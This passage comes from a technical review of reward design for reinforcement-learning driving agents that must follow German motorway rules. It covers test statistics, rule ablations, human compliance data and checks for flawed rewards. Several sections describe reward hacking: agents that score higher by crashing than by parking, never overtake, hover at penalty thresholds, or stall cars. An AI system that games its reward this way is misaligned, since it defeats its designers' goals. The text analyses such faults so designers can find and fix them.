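| Time in the second lane | 22.1% | 11.8% | 34.5% | 11.9% |
| Time in the third lane | 13.8% | 0.2% | 8.4% | 0.4% |

They also gave the agents fixed desired speeds and measured how fast they drove. All values are in metres per second:

| Desired speed | Motorway agent, in traffic | Motorway agent, empty road | Merging agent, in traffic | Merging agent, empty road |
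|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12.8 | 13.2 | 10.8 | 13.3 |
| 17 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 13.5 | 18.6 |
| 22 | 21.1 | 21.9 | 14.7 | 23.7 |
| 25 | 23.4 | 24.8 | 15.1 | 26.5 |
| 30 | 25.7 | 29.2 | 15.3 | 30.4 |

At a desired speed of 30 m/s, the motorway agent fell 4.3 m/s short in traffic but only 0.8 m/s short on an empty road, so most of the shortfall came from waiting behind other vehicles. The agent also drove at close to 12 and 17 m/s when those were the desired speeds, although its training covered only 80 to 115 km/h (about 22 to 32 m/s).

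The merging agent learned to speed up on the ramp, but a high desired speed made it harder to leave the ramp, or to brake in time when the next lane was occupied. As a result, its crash rate rose again in the second half of training. A designer should therefore test the agent at intervals during training and keep the best version, which may not be the last.

### How much the figures can support

Two crashes in 100 runs are consistent with a true crash rate from about 0.2% to 7%, using a 95% confidence interval. One crash is consistent with 0.03% to 5.4%, and four with 1.1% to 9.9%. These ranges overlap widely, so the results do not show that the combined agent merged less safely than the agent trained only on merging.

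The distances between crashes are less precise than they look. If the motorway agent crashed twice and drove 98.4 km per crash, it covered about 197 km, or 2 km per run. Two crashes in that distance are consistent with a true average of anywhere from 27 km to about 800 km between crashes. The merging agent's 29 km is the whole distance it drove, because it crashed once.

The violation time share has a similar weakness. Both agents tested on the merging road drove about 29 km, which takes roughly 37 minutes at their average speeds. A share of 0.87% is therefore about 19 seconds of rule-breaking and 0.5% is about 11 seconds, so the combined agent's apparent advantage is about eight seconds.

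The share also covers only two of the four rules, leaving out keeping right and moving into the acceleration lane. Wolf and colleagues add the time the agent spends following too closely to the time it spends overtaking on the right. An agent with a share of 1.5% might therefore tailgate for almost a minute in every hour, or it might always keep the right distance but occasionally drive slightly faster than a car to its left.

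The only evidence that the agents keep right is the time they spend in each lane, which Wolf and colleagues call a weak indicator. The motorway agent spent 36% of its time outside the right-most lane. This could be entirely lawful if it was overtaking a string of lorries, but mostly unlawful if the right lane was free. On the merging road, lane 0 may include the ramp where every joining car starts, so some of the time in that lane may not be evidence of keeping right.

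A low violation share can indicate bad driving. The merging agent's violation share was low early in training and rose when the agent began to leave the ramp more often. Passing on the right does not count as a violation on the ramp, so an agent that never joined the motorway could score very well. The designer should report the share of completed merges alongside the violations.

The biggest gap is that Wolf and colleagues did not train an agent without the rule terms, so some of the good behaviour might have appeared anyway. For example, the collision penalty alone teaches an agent to keep some distance. They also report only one agent for each set-up, although two training runs with the same reward can produce agents that drive differently.

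### Training with and without rules

Talamini, Bartoli and colleagues (2020), in *On the Impact of the Rules on Autonomous Drive Learning*, made the comparison that is missing here, though on a network of short roads and junctions instead of a motorway. Forty simulated cars shared one policy. At each step, a car earned its speed divided by the top speed, minus a penalty of w for each of three rules it was breaking:

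- **Junctions.** Do not drive faster than 10 at a junction or within two car lengths of one. The top speed is 50 in the same units.
- **Distance.** Be able to stop within the gap to the car ahead.
- **Right lane.** Do not stay out of the right-hand lane if no car is in view there.

In one condition w was 0 for all three rules, and in the other it was 1. When w is 1, a single breach cancels the reward for driving at top speed. Talamini and colleagues trained the agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that adjusts the policy in small steps. They repeated the training 20 times, with 500 rounds of learning each time. They ran the whole experiment in two versions, one where crashed cars disappeared after 20 time steps and one where they returned to the traffic.

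The cars trained with rules drove more slowly and crashed less in both versions, and their speeds differed less from car to car. Talamini and colleagues then tested the policies from the second version with 10 to 80 cars on the same roads. The number of crashes kept rising as they added cars trained without rules, but stayed much lower for cars trained with them. Beyond a certain density, however, adding more cars trained with rules no longer increased the total distance driven, because the roads became congested. The results appear as graphs, without a table of values.

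This is good evidence that rule terms can change how agents drive, and that the change persists in denser traffic than they trained in. It is weaker evidence that the agents obey the rules, because the experiment measured speed, crashes and total reward, but not how often the cars broke each rule. The experiment also turned all three rules on or off together, so the right-lane rule may have contributed nothing.

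The distance rule may have worked mainly as a speed limit. When no car is in view, the program sets the gap to the limit of the driver's view, which is 50. After subtracting a car length of 7, the car has to be able to stop within 43. With a braking rate of 2, its speed must satisfy

v² / (2 × 2) ≤ 43, so v ≤ 13.1

A car driving faster than about a quarter of the top speed therefore breaks the distance rule even on an empty road. The printed formula multiplies by the braking rate, while the one used here divides by it. Multiplying would lower the limit to about 3. With either formula, slower driving could explain much of the improvement in safety.

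The cars without rules also had little incentive to avoid crashes. They received no collision penalty and only lost reward while standing still. In the version where crashed cars returned, they stood still for at most 20 steps, or four seconds of a 100-second drive, and then needed time to regain speed. Agents with an explicit collision penalty, like those of Wolf and colleagues, would probably gain less safety from added rule terms.

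#### Removing one rule at a time

Dagda and colleagues also left out one rule at a time and trained each version three times. Removing the distance rule raised distance violations from 5.9% to 8.0%, an increase larger than the variation between training runs, which was at most 0.4 percentage points. Including the rule therefore prevented about a quarter of the violations that occurred without it. Removing the speed rule raised speed violations only from 0.1% to 0.2%, which is within that variation. The model had already learned most of this rule from demonstrations.

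In the same comparison, distance violations fell slightly, to 5.5%, when the give-way rule was removed. Learning one rule may therefore interfere slightly with learning another, but the difference is about as large as the variation between runs. The effect could be stronger in a motorway agent, since a heavy keep-right penalty can make it move into gaps that are too short.

### How often human drivers keep the rules

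A violation share is easier to judge next to the corresponding share for human drivers. Maierhofer and colleagues checked their recordings of human drivers, most of them from highD, against eight formal rules:

| Rule | Vehicles that kept it throughout the recording |
|---|---|
| Safe distance to the vehicle ahead | 62.9% |
| Speed limits | 77.9% |
| No unnecessary hard braking | 94.9% |
| Not driving faster than traffic to the left | 99.2% |
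| All eight rules | 36.6% |

The safe-distance result is striking because the test was lenient. It used a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 10 m/s² for the following vehicle and 10.5 m/s² for the one ahead. With both at 30 m/s, the required distance is only 11 m, about a fifth of the 54 m given by the "half the speedometer" rule. But the required distance is much longer when the vehicle ahead is slower. A car at 35 m/s needs 49 m behind a lorry at 22 m/s, so a driver who gets within 40 m of the lorry before pulling out breaks the rule. Late lane changes like this may explain many of the violations.

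Maierhofer and colleagues have no figure for keeping right. They also could not test the rule about making room for joining traffic, because the recordings had no access ramps.

#### Vehicles and seconds

These are percentages of vehicles, whereas Wolf and colleagues report percentages of time, and the two can differ greatly. According to *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026), highD contains about 110,000 vehicle paths from six motorways near Cologne, each on a stretch of about 420 m. A car at 30 m/s crosses that distance in 14 seconds.

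Suppose an agent breaks a rule for 1.5% of its driving time. If each breach lasts one second, the agent commits one every 67 seconds on average, and about 22% of 14-second recordings would contain a breach. If each lasts ten seconds, it commits one every 11 minutes, and fewer than 4% of recordings would contain one. To compare the agent with the drivers in highD, a designer should cut the agent's test drives into 14-second pieces and apply the same formula to both.

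Esterle and colleagues used both ways of counting. For rules about a whole manoeuvre, such as merging in turn, they flagged each vehicle that broke the rule at least once. At a German merging section, about 1% of vehicles did. For the safe-distance rule, they found that drivers were too close about 8% of the time, assuming a one-second reaction time. That is well above the motorway agent's 1.5%, even though that figure also includes overtaking on the right. But the human drivers were in dense merging traffic, and Wolf and colleagues do not give the minimum distance they used.

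The choice of denominator matters just as much. Esterle and colleagues also checked whether drivers left a safe gap to the vehicle behind when changing lanes. Roughly one in four lane changes violated this rule, but violations made up almost none of the total driving time because the study's definition treats a lane change as a single moment.

#### Severity

Both ways of counting treat a gap one metre too short the same as a gap forty metres too short. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (Bogdoll, Nekolla et al., 2022) scores the degree of compliance instead, using recordings of traffic in six US cities and the American rule of thumb that a driver should stay three seconds behind the vehicle ahead. The score is the actual gap divided by the distance the car covers in three seconds, capped at 1.

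The drivers' average score was 0.867. More than half kept the full distance, almost 80% scored at least 0.75, and hardly any scored below 0.4. Half the speedometer reading corresponds to a score of 0.6, and a quarter, below which German fines rise sharply, corresponds to 0.3. The American drivers therefore often broke the three-second rule but rarely came close enough for a high German fine, though they were driving in cities and suburbs, not on motorways.

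The spread of the scores is more useful than the average. An average of 0.87 could mean that every driver scores 0.87 and the roads are fairly safe, or that 87% of drivers score 1 and the other 13% score 0, which means they are touching the car in front.

### A test protocol

A test of the German motorway rules could combine these ideas. For each rule, the designer needs a condition for when it applies, a condition for a breach, and a measure of severity. The thresholds below are illustrative:

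| Rule | Divide by | Count as a breach | Measure of severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep right | Time in which the right lane is free for 20 seconds, including time spent in it | Driving in another lane | Longest stay outside the right lane |
| Do not overtake on the right | Time beside a vehicle to the left, without a queue | Driving faster than that vehicle | Speed difference, and number of completed passes |
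| Keep a minimum distance | Time with a vehicle less than 3 seconds ahead | Less than half the speedometer, after any allowance for cut-ins | Share of time below a quarter of the speedometer |
| Stay out of the acceleration lane | Number of acceleration lanes passed on the motorway | Moving into one | Number of vehicles passed while in it |

The designer should report these figures separately, along with crashes, average speed and completed merges. Readers can then immediately spot an agent that obeys every rule by driving very slowly in the right-hand lane.

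#### Agents to compare

To find out what each term contributes, the designer needs six versions of the agent: one with all four rule terms, one with none, and four that each leave out a different term. Training each version five times takes 30 runs. If an agent keeps right just as often without the keep-right term, the term is either too weak or unnecessary.

Under a priority switch, a rule still affects the agent after its term is set to zero. Breaking the rule still triggers the switch, so the agent receives 0 in place of its driving-style reward. This discourages breaking the rule if that reward is a bonus for speed, but encourages it if the reward is a penalty for driving too slowly. To remove the rule, the designer also has to take its condition out of the switch.

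#### Traffic the agent has not met

Wolf and colleagues tested their agents in the same kind of traffic as in training, except for the speed tests, which used an empty road. Denser traffic can change the results considerably. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) reports that a town-driving agent trained among 20 other vehicles succeeded in 57% of its test drives at that density, but in only 33% with 40 vehicles.

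For the motorway rules, each traffic density tests something different. An empty road tests whether the agent keeps right when nothing is in its way. Moderate traffic creates the most opportunities to overtake, and dense traffic brings cut-ins, short gaps and queues in the left lane. The behaviour of the other drivers also matters, so some of them should brake hard and cut in closely. Yan and colleagues varied both density and driving style in their tests.

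#### Enough kilometres

Tests of only 100 episodes are still common. *DiDrive* (2026) tests a driving agent at several traffic densities and in an unfamiliar town, but reports results over 100 episodes. With that many episodes, a measured success rate of 50% is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 40% to 60%.

Measuring crash rates takes far more driving. Suppose an agent crashes about once every 98 km. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new version crashes half as often, the designer has to test each version for nearly 5,000 km, or about 2,500 runs of the length used by Wolf and colleagues. To show with 95% confidence that an agent crashes less than once every 1,000 km, the designer needs 3,000 km of driving without a crash.

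Violations are more frequent, but successive time steps are not independent. The motorway agent's 1.52% amounts to about two minutes of violations in 197 km. If each violation lasted four seconds, there were about 30 of them, which is consistent with a true share from 1% to just over 2%. The designer should therefore count separate violations as well as the time they take, and base the margin of error on the count.

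The ban on entering the acceleration lane matters most when a queue has formed beside an empty acceleration lane, which may rarely happen in random traffic. The designer can build such scenes, as Sisask and colleagues did for junctions. If the agent stays out of the acceleration lane in all 300 varied scenes, its true rate of breaking the rule in scenes of that kind is probably below 1%.

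## Checking a rule reward for faults

A designer can find many faults in a reward by examining it before training an agent on it. Knox, Allievi and colleagues proposed eight checks for finding them in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021; journal version 2023). They applied the checks to 19 publications on learned driving and examined ten of these closely, asking the researchers for details that the papers left out. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* found no other method for validating driving rewards.

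### Eight checks on a motorway reward

The example is a reward for a 2 km trip. It combines the four motorway rules with a collision penalty and, so that parking is not the best choice, a reward for progress. The values are illustrative:

- +50 for each kilometre of progress;
- −200 for a collision, which ends the trip;
- −1 for each second of staying out of a free right lane, driving faster than a vehicle to the left, or following too closely;
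- −5 for moving from the motorway into an acceleration lane.

| Check | What the designer looks for | Result for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Terms that reward a way of driving instead of an outcome | Depends on how closely each rule term follows the law |
| Preference order | Pairs of drives that the reward ranks differently from people | Crashing halfway scores −150 and parking scores 0, so this pair is in the right order |
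| Risk tolerance | The crash rate at which driving and parking score the same | One crash per 4 km, which is far too many |
| Learnable loopholes | Bad habits of the trained agent that raise its return | A fast pass on the right costs less than a slow one |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that people care about and the reward omits | Comfort, arrival time, room for joining traffic |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | Following distance and collisions overlap |
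| Trial-and-error design | Weights tuned until the agent drove well | Likely, because the law supplies no weights |
| Incomplete description | Missing details of the learning problem | No discount factor or time step yet |

Knox and colleagues treat failing any of the first four checks as a definite flaw and failing any of the others as a warning.

The progress term has two weaknesses. It adds 50 per kilometre at any speed, so only discounting gives the agent a reason to arrive sooner. It also gives the same average score to an agent that always stops halfway and to one that completes half its trips and never starts the rest. Knox and colleagues would prefer a taxi service that cancels half the time to one that always drops them off halfway. A bonus for arriving would give a higher score to the agent that completes half its trips.

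The preference check works for rules as well as crashes. In the example, one second of tailgating subtracts as much reward as 20 m of progress adds, and a collision subtracts as much as 200 seconds of tailgating. A designer can ask whether a traffic lawyer would accept those trade-offs. As with the penalties discussed earlier, an agent that would otherwise tailgate for more than 200 seconds may even get more reward by crashing.

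Most published rewards are incompletely described. Only one of the ten papers examined closely gave a full description of its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode. Wolf and colleagues, for example, do not give the sizes of their reward terms, so nobody can work out how many crashes their reward would tolerate.

### Crashing compared with staying parked

For the preference check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway through its trip with one that never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. The comparison was possible for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine gave the crash a higher return.

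The original reward for the CARLA simulator unintentionally favours crashing over staying parked. It adds 1 for every metre of progress and subtracts at most 0.00002 for collision damage. On a 1 km route, a car that crashes halfway scores about 501 and a parked car scores 0, because the progress over half the route outweighs everything else in the reward.

Some of these figures depend on assumptions about route length and speed. One of the seven rewards also came from a racing game, where crashes injure nobody. Most of the gaps are so large that different assumptions would not change the order.

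### How many kilometres per crash

A reward can score a crash lower than never driving and still score an agent that crashes far too often higher than one that never drives. To measure this, the designer finds the mix of successful trips and crashes that scores the same as never driving.

In the example, a successful trip scores +100, parking scores 0, and a crash halfway scores 50 − 200 = −150. Let p be the share of trips that succeed. Driving and parking score the same when

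p × 100 + (1 − p) × (−150) = 0, so p = 0.6

The car then completes three trips for every two crashes. It covers 6 km on the successful trips and 1 km on each failed one, which makes 8 km and two crashes, or 4 km per crash. The general formula is

km per crash = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

Any agent that crashes less often than once per 4 km therefore scores better by driving than by staying parked.

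Knox and colleagues ran this calculation on the two rewards that had passed the preference check. One came out at 0.11 km per crash and the other, from LeTS-Drive, at 1.02 km. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than the LeTS-Drive reward. For comparison, they estimated that drunk 16- to 17-year-old American drivers travel about 2,000 times the LeTS-Drive distance between police-recorded crashes.

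Suppose the designer of the motorway reward wants at least 100,000 km per crash. That distance is 50,000 trip lengths, so 49,999.5 successful trips have to balance one crash. The crash must then score

−49,999.5 × 100 ≈ −5,000,000

A quicker way to get almost the same number is to multiply the reward per kilometre, 50, by the number of kilometres per crash.

#### The objection that the agent will never move

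With a penalty this large, the agent may learn to stay parked. Wolf and colleagues' motorway agent crashed about once every 98 km. At −5 million per crash, that agent would lose about 51,000 in reward per kilometre from crashes and gain 50 from progress. An untrained agent crashes far more often, so it would learn to stay parked long before it learned to drive well.

Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but reply that the reward defines the task and should not depend on how well the agent currently drives. A penalty small enough to get a beginner moving is too small for a competent driver, so the designer would have to keep raising it anyway. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value during training. They leave testing both ideas to future work.

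Jaeger and colleagues used a reward that fails the preference check, yet an agent trained with it became one of the better learned drivers in CARLA. The reward gives 100 points for a completed route and subtracts 1 for a collision, so an agent that crashes halfway scores 49, while one that never sets off scores 0.

The check therefore does not predict how well training will go. Finishing every route without a crash still earns the highest possible return under Jaeger and colleagues' reward. But the reward ranks an imperfect driver and a parked car in the wrong order, and someone has to compare the two before putting the car on a road. A designer could train with a small penalty and use the strict value to decide whether the result is fit to drive.

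### Rule terms as goals or as hints

Reward shaping adds reward to guide learning rather than to measure the outcome people want. Knox and colleagues sum up the usual advice as "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them." They found shaping in at least 13 of the 19 publications. Researchers rewarded agents for staying near the lane centre, passing other vehicles or keeping far from them, and penalised lane changes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages the agent from moving away from a pedestrian or an erratic driver.

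Eight of the closely examined papers used shaping, and none of the eight stated which part of the reward was the real goal and which was guidance. This makes it hard to tell whether an agent drives badly because it has learned poorly or because it has learned exactly what the reward encourages.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) agrees that reward shaping can lower the best achievable performance, but notes that it still helps agents learn and that no better method has replaced it.

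A reward for following a traffic rule is hard to classify as either shaping or a measure of a real goal. "Drive in the right lane" describes a way of driving, which suggests shaping. But people also want cars to obey the law for its own sake, and Knox and colleagues list obeying the law among the outcomes that a driving reward should measure. They classify a reward for keeping right by where the car drives. It measures a real goal in US states that require drivers to keep right except when passing, and is only shaping elsewhere.

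German law requires drivers to keep right, but the design of the reward term still matters. A penalty for staying out of a free right lane measures a breach, while a bonus for every second in the right lane is partly shaping, because it also favours that lane when the StVO lets drivers leave it. A practical test is to look for scenes in which the term lowers the return of a driver who has broken no rule.

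#### Shaping that cannot change the goal

Some forms of shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged. In the best-known one, from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), the designer gives each state s a value Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

F = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Suppose Φ is 1 in the right lane and 0 elsewhere, and the discount factor is 0.9. Moving into the right lane adds 0.9. Moving out again at the next step subtracts 1, which discounting reduces to 0.9, so weaving in and out gains nothing.

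The agent also gains nothing in the long run by staying in the right lane. Each further step there subtracts 0.1, and the discounted total of these deductions is also 0.9. This kind of shaping can therefore help an agent discover the right lane sooner, but it cannot make the agent obey a rule that the rest of the reward leaves out. A designer who wants the agent to keep right needs an ordinary penalty that changes which policy is best.

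#### Setting the size from the law

Knox and colleagues considered measuring lawfulness by the legal penalties a driver would face. Fines, time lost in court and time in prison come in different units, and none of them measures the harm to other people. The reward's collision penalty may already account for some of that harm.

One suggestion is to express everything in money. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. On a German motorway, the price of tailgating could come from the schedule of fines, which starts at €25 for this offence. But an agent trained on that price would tailgate whenever the time saved was worth more than the fine. The law forbids tailgating however much time it saves, so the fine can only serve as a lower limit for the penalty.

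### Faults that rule terms cause

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in a way its designers did not intend, into two overlapping kinds. In one, the agent exploits a flawed reward, and in the other it exploits a gap in the simulated environment. Designers can use this distinction to decide what to repair. For example, they would change the reward if the agent passes on the right because the penalty is too small, but change the simulated traffic if the agent tailgates because simulated drivers never brake hard.

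To find a loophole, Knox and colleagues recommend taking a drive that contains a bad habit, changing it just enough to remove the habit, and calculating the return for both versions. If the original drive scores higher, the reward encourages the habit.

Loopholes can be subtle. Many of the agents that learned to wait at green lights under the older Roach reward later stopped, but Jaeger and colleagues found that they still approached green lights more slowly than usual, presumably to catch the next red one. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* calls it impractical to search for such habits by hand in a domain as complex as driving, and suggests building on programs that generate critical traffic scenes automatically.

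#### Never overtaking at all

An agent in the right lane can avoid every penalty for passing on the right by driving no faster than the cars to its left. The law sometimes requires this, but it is a fault if the agent never uses a free left lane to overtake. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* describes a similar result, in which shaping combined with safety rewards leaves an agent following slow vehicles indefinitely.

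Suppose a car in the middle lane drives at 25 m/s and the agent could drive at 30 m/s. The extra speed adds 0.2 per step. To overtake, the agent has to spend 20 steps in the left lane, where it loses a right-lane bonus of 0.3 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, overtaking changes the return by

−0.1 × 8.78 + 0.2 × 1.22 = −0.64

so the agent holds back. With a discount factor of 0.99 the change is about +14.5, and the agent overtakes. Replacing the bonus with a penalty that exempts overtaking also solves the problem, even at 0.9.

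Counting violations will not reveal this fault, because the agent breaks no rule. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports a similar case, in which an early version of a model for simulated drivers improved its speed score mainly by making cars stall. The researchers detected this by also measuring the share of cars that had almost stopped and the average speed relative to real drivers. On a motorway with the left lane free, the designer could compare the agent's speed with and without a slower car to its left.

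#### Hovering at a threshold

If a penalty starts abruptly at a limit, the agent can often earn the highest return by driving right beside that limit. It may pass a queue 19.9 km/h faster than the queue is moving, or follow at a gap in metres of exactly half its speed in km/h. A histogram of its gaps or speed differences will then have a sharp peak just on the lawful side of the limit.

An agent that keeps exactly the minimum gap never breaks the rule in a simulator with perfect measurements, but on a road its sensors make errors. If the minimum is 54 m and the error has a standard deviation of 1 m, an agent that aims for 54 m leaves too short a gap half the time. Aiming for 56 m reduces this to about 2%. The designer can start the penalty a few metres above the minimum and add sensor noise during training, so that the agent learns to leave a margin.

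A threshold can also fail to teach a manoeuvre. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026) trained agents in SUMO to drive along a town road with traffic lights and a pedestrian crossing. A passenger could ask for fast driving, comfortable driving or a stop. At each step the agent changed its speed by up to 3 m/s.

At first, the researchers penalised the agent for failing to brake within a set distance of a red light or an occupied crossing. The agent then stopped too early. When they shortened the distance, it learned to avoid the penalty and drive on illegally.

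They solved the problem by placing an imaginary car of zero length at the stop line whenever the light was yellow or red or a pedestrian was detected. The reward already had terms for following another car, including a penalty that grew steeply as the time to collision fell from 2 seconds towards zero, so the agent could now treat a red light like a stationary car and slow down gradually.

Both the fast and the comfortable agent completed 25 test runs without a collision, but this is still consistent with a crash rate of about one run in nine. Braoui and colleagues report speeds, gaps and collisions but not how many red lights the agents ran, so the evidence that the agents stop lawfully is mainly the paper's description and speed curves.

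The reward may still contain a loophole. Stopping correctly at a red light earns 2, while driving at the speed limit on an open road earns 3 in fast mode and only 1.5 in comfort mode. If the agent receives the 2 at every step while it waits, the comfortable agent earns more at red lights than while driving, so it could gain by missing green lights. The results show no clear sign of this, since the comfortable agent was only 0.1 m/s slower on average. Reducing the stopping reward to less than 1.5 would remove the incentive.

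The imaginary car would also work on a motorway ramp. If the designer places one at the end of the acceleration lane, then with the braking values used earlier, the following-distance term starts to apply 105 m before the end for an agent driving at 30 m/s.

#### Lane changes for the bonus

A right-lane bonus can make an agent dart into short gaps between lorries. This shows up as a high number of lane changes per kilometre, many of which last only a few seconds and don't get the agent ahead of any other vehicle.

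Leaving out a lane bonus can also make agents change lanes needlessly. In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents kept switching between two or three lanes when there was no traffic beside them. They settled down after the researchers added a constant reward for the right-most lane and tuned its size. One likely explanation is that every lane was equally good on an empty road, so the agents had no reason to stay in one.

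A small penalty for each lane change addresses both cases. Suppose the right lane gives 0.05 more reward per second than the middle lane. Moving into a gap there for four seconds gains 0.2, and staying for twenty seconds gains 1.0. If the agent loses 0.15 for each change, once moving in and once moving out, the short visit loses 0.1 overall and the long one still gains 0.7. The penalty is itself a form of shaping, so it should be too small to discourage a lane change that avoids danger.

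#### Counting distance and collisions twice

A short gap is dangerous because it can lead to a crash, and the collision penalty already accounts for crashes. Adding a distance penalty counts part of that danger twice. The agent may then keep gaps much longer than the law requires, or refuse to merge.

How much the collision and distance terms overlap depends on the size of the collision penalty. Suppose tailgating doubles the crash rate, from one per 100,000 km to one per 50,000 km. With a collision penalty of 200, the added risk lowers the expected reward by 0.002 per kilometre. The agent would ignore this, so nearly all of its incentive to keep its distance has to come from the distance term. With a penalty of 5 million, the added risk lowers the expected reward by 50 per kilometre, which equals the entire reward for progress, and the agent would keep its distance without a separate term.

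When reward terms overlap, Knox and colleagues advise giving the shared part its own term or removing it from all terms but one. The designer could let the collision penalty cover the danger and keep only a small distance penalty for breaking the law. If the gaps hardly change when the agent is retrained without the distance term, that term was redundant.

### Tuning by trial and error

Most designers choose reward weights by training an agent, watching it drive, changing them and training again. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues worked this way. Braoui and colleagues also chose their reward values by "empirical fine-tuning".

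Knox and colleagues object that tuning the weights in this way changes the definition of the task to suit one solution. The weights may work only with the algorithm, training time and traffic used for tuning. Knox and colleagues accept two exceptions. The designer may tune a shaping term that is kept separate from the true reward, and may correct the reward when the agent's behaviour shows that the designer had misunderstood the goal.

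In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested how serious the problem is, using a small grid world with food and water in different corners. The agent has to eat as often as possible but can eat only when it is not thirsty. They trained agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how often the agents were fed.

The rankings changed almost completely with the settings. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In one of the most extreme cases, agents trained on the same reward scored about 94,000 with a discount factor of 0.8 and about 13,000 with 0.99. A designer who changes a motorway agent's discount factor therefore has to check all the reward weights again.

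Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience to design a reward for the same task. Of these, 53% submitted a reward whose best policy failed to solve the task in at least one layout. Twenty-two people had tried several rewards and had one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Of these 22, 68% had discarded a reward that did much better with a standard algorithm than the one they submitted.

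The rewards were invalid mainly because people scored each situation by how good it seemed, without considering how the scores would add up. One participant gave the agent 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, so the agent's best policy was to stand at the water and drink forever. A designer who adds a right-lane bonus makes the same mistake if they don't add up what an agent would collect by never overtaking.

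Trial and error is still useful for finding faults. The designer can reduce the risk of overfitting by writing down the exchange rates and the required distance per crash before training, and by testing the final weights in traffic not used for tuning.

### Letting a model write the reward

Vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, can do some of this work. One approach uses the model's output as the reward. *DriveVLM-RL* describes systems that compare the camera image with a sentence about good or bad driving and reward the agent according to the match. Larger models can assess a scene in more detail but take much longer, so the design in *DriveVLM-RL* calculates rewards separately from the driving. Matching images to sentences is also a poor test for many traffic rules, because a gap of 50 m looks almost the same as the 54 m that a driver should keep.

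The other approach has a model write the reward as program code, which then runs at normal speed. In *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2025), several copies of GPT-4o divide the work. Training has five stages, and one copy sets a goal for the next stage. Others analyse earlier results and write both a new reward and a curriculum, the order in which the agent practises in easier and harder traffic. The system trains agents on five such pairs in parallel and tests them, and another copy chooses the best from the statistics and video.

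The researchers compared this system, OGR, with rewards written by an expert and with two earlier systems based on language models, AutoReward and LearningFlow. The table gives the success rates in 100 test drives each, on a multi-lane overtaking task in dense CARLA traffic:

| Method | Who writes the reward | Who writes the curriculum | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Expert | None | 62% |
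| Training with a curriculum | Expert | Expert | 77% |
| AutoReward, first version | Model | None | 48% |
| AutoReward, after five revisions | Model | None | 70% |
| LearningFlow | Model | Model | 85% |
| OGR | Model | Model | 93% |

The first reward that AutoReward wrote did worse than the expert's, and revision raised its success rate by 22 percentage points. Revising against test results therefore seems to matter more than the quality of the model's first draft. The final reward beat the expert's by 8 points, a difference that could be due to chance over 100 drives. The curriculum accounts for much of the remaining improvement, since adding one raised success by 15 points even with an expert's reward.

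None of these figures measures whether the agent obeys traffic rules. A drive counts as successful if the car reaches its destination in time without a collision, so an agent could tailgate and pass on the right throughout and still score 100%. The automated search also works by trial and error, and it can tune a reward to one simulator faster than a person could.

To use such a system for the German rules, the designer would have to add the violation measures to the score the system uses to select rewards, and keep some test scenes out of the search. The reward code may also need variables that the simulator does not yet supply. In OGR, a model can request such a variable, and a human expert decides whether to add it. For the motorway rules, the requests would probably include the type of each lane and the time since another car cut in.
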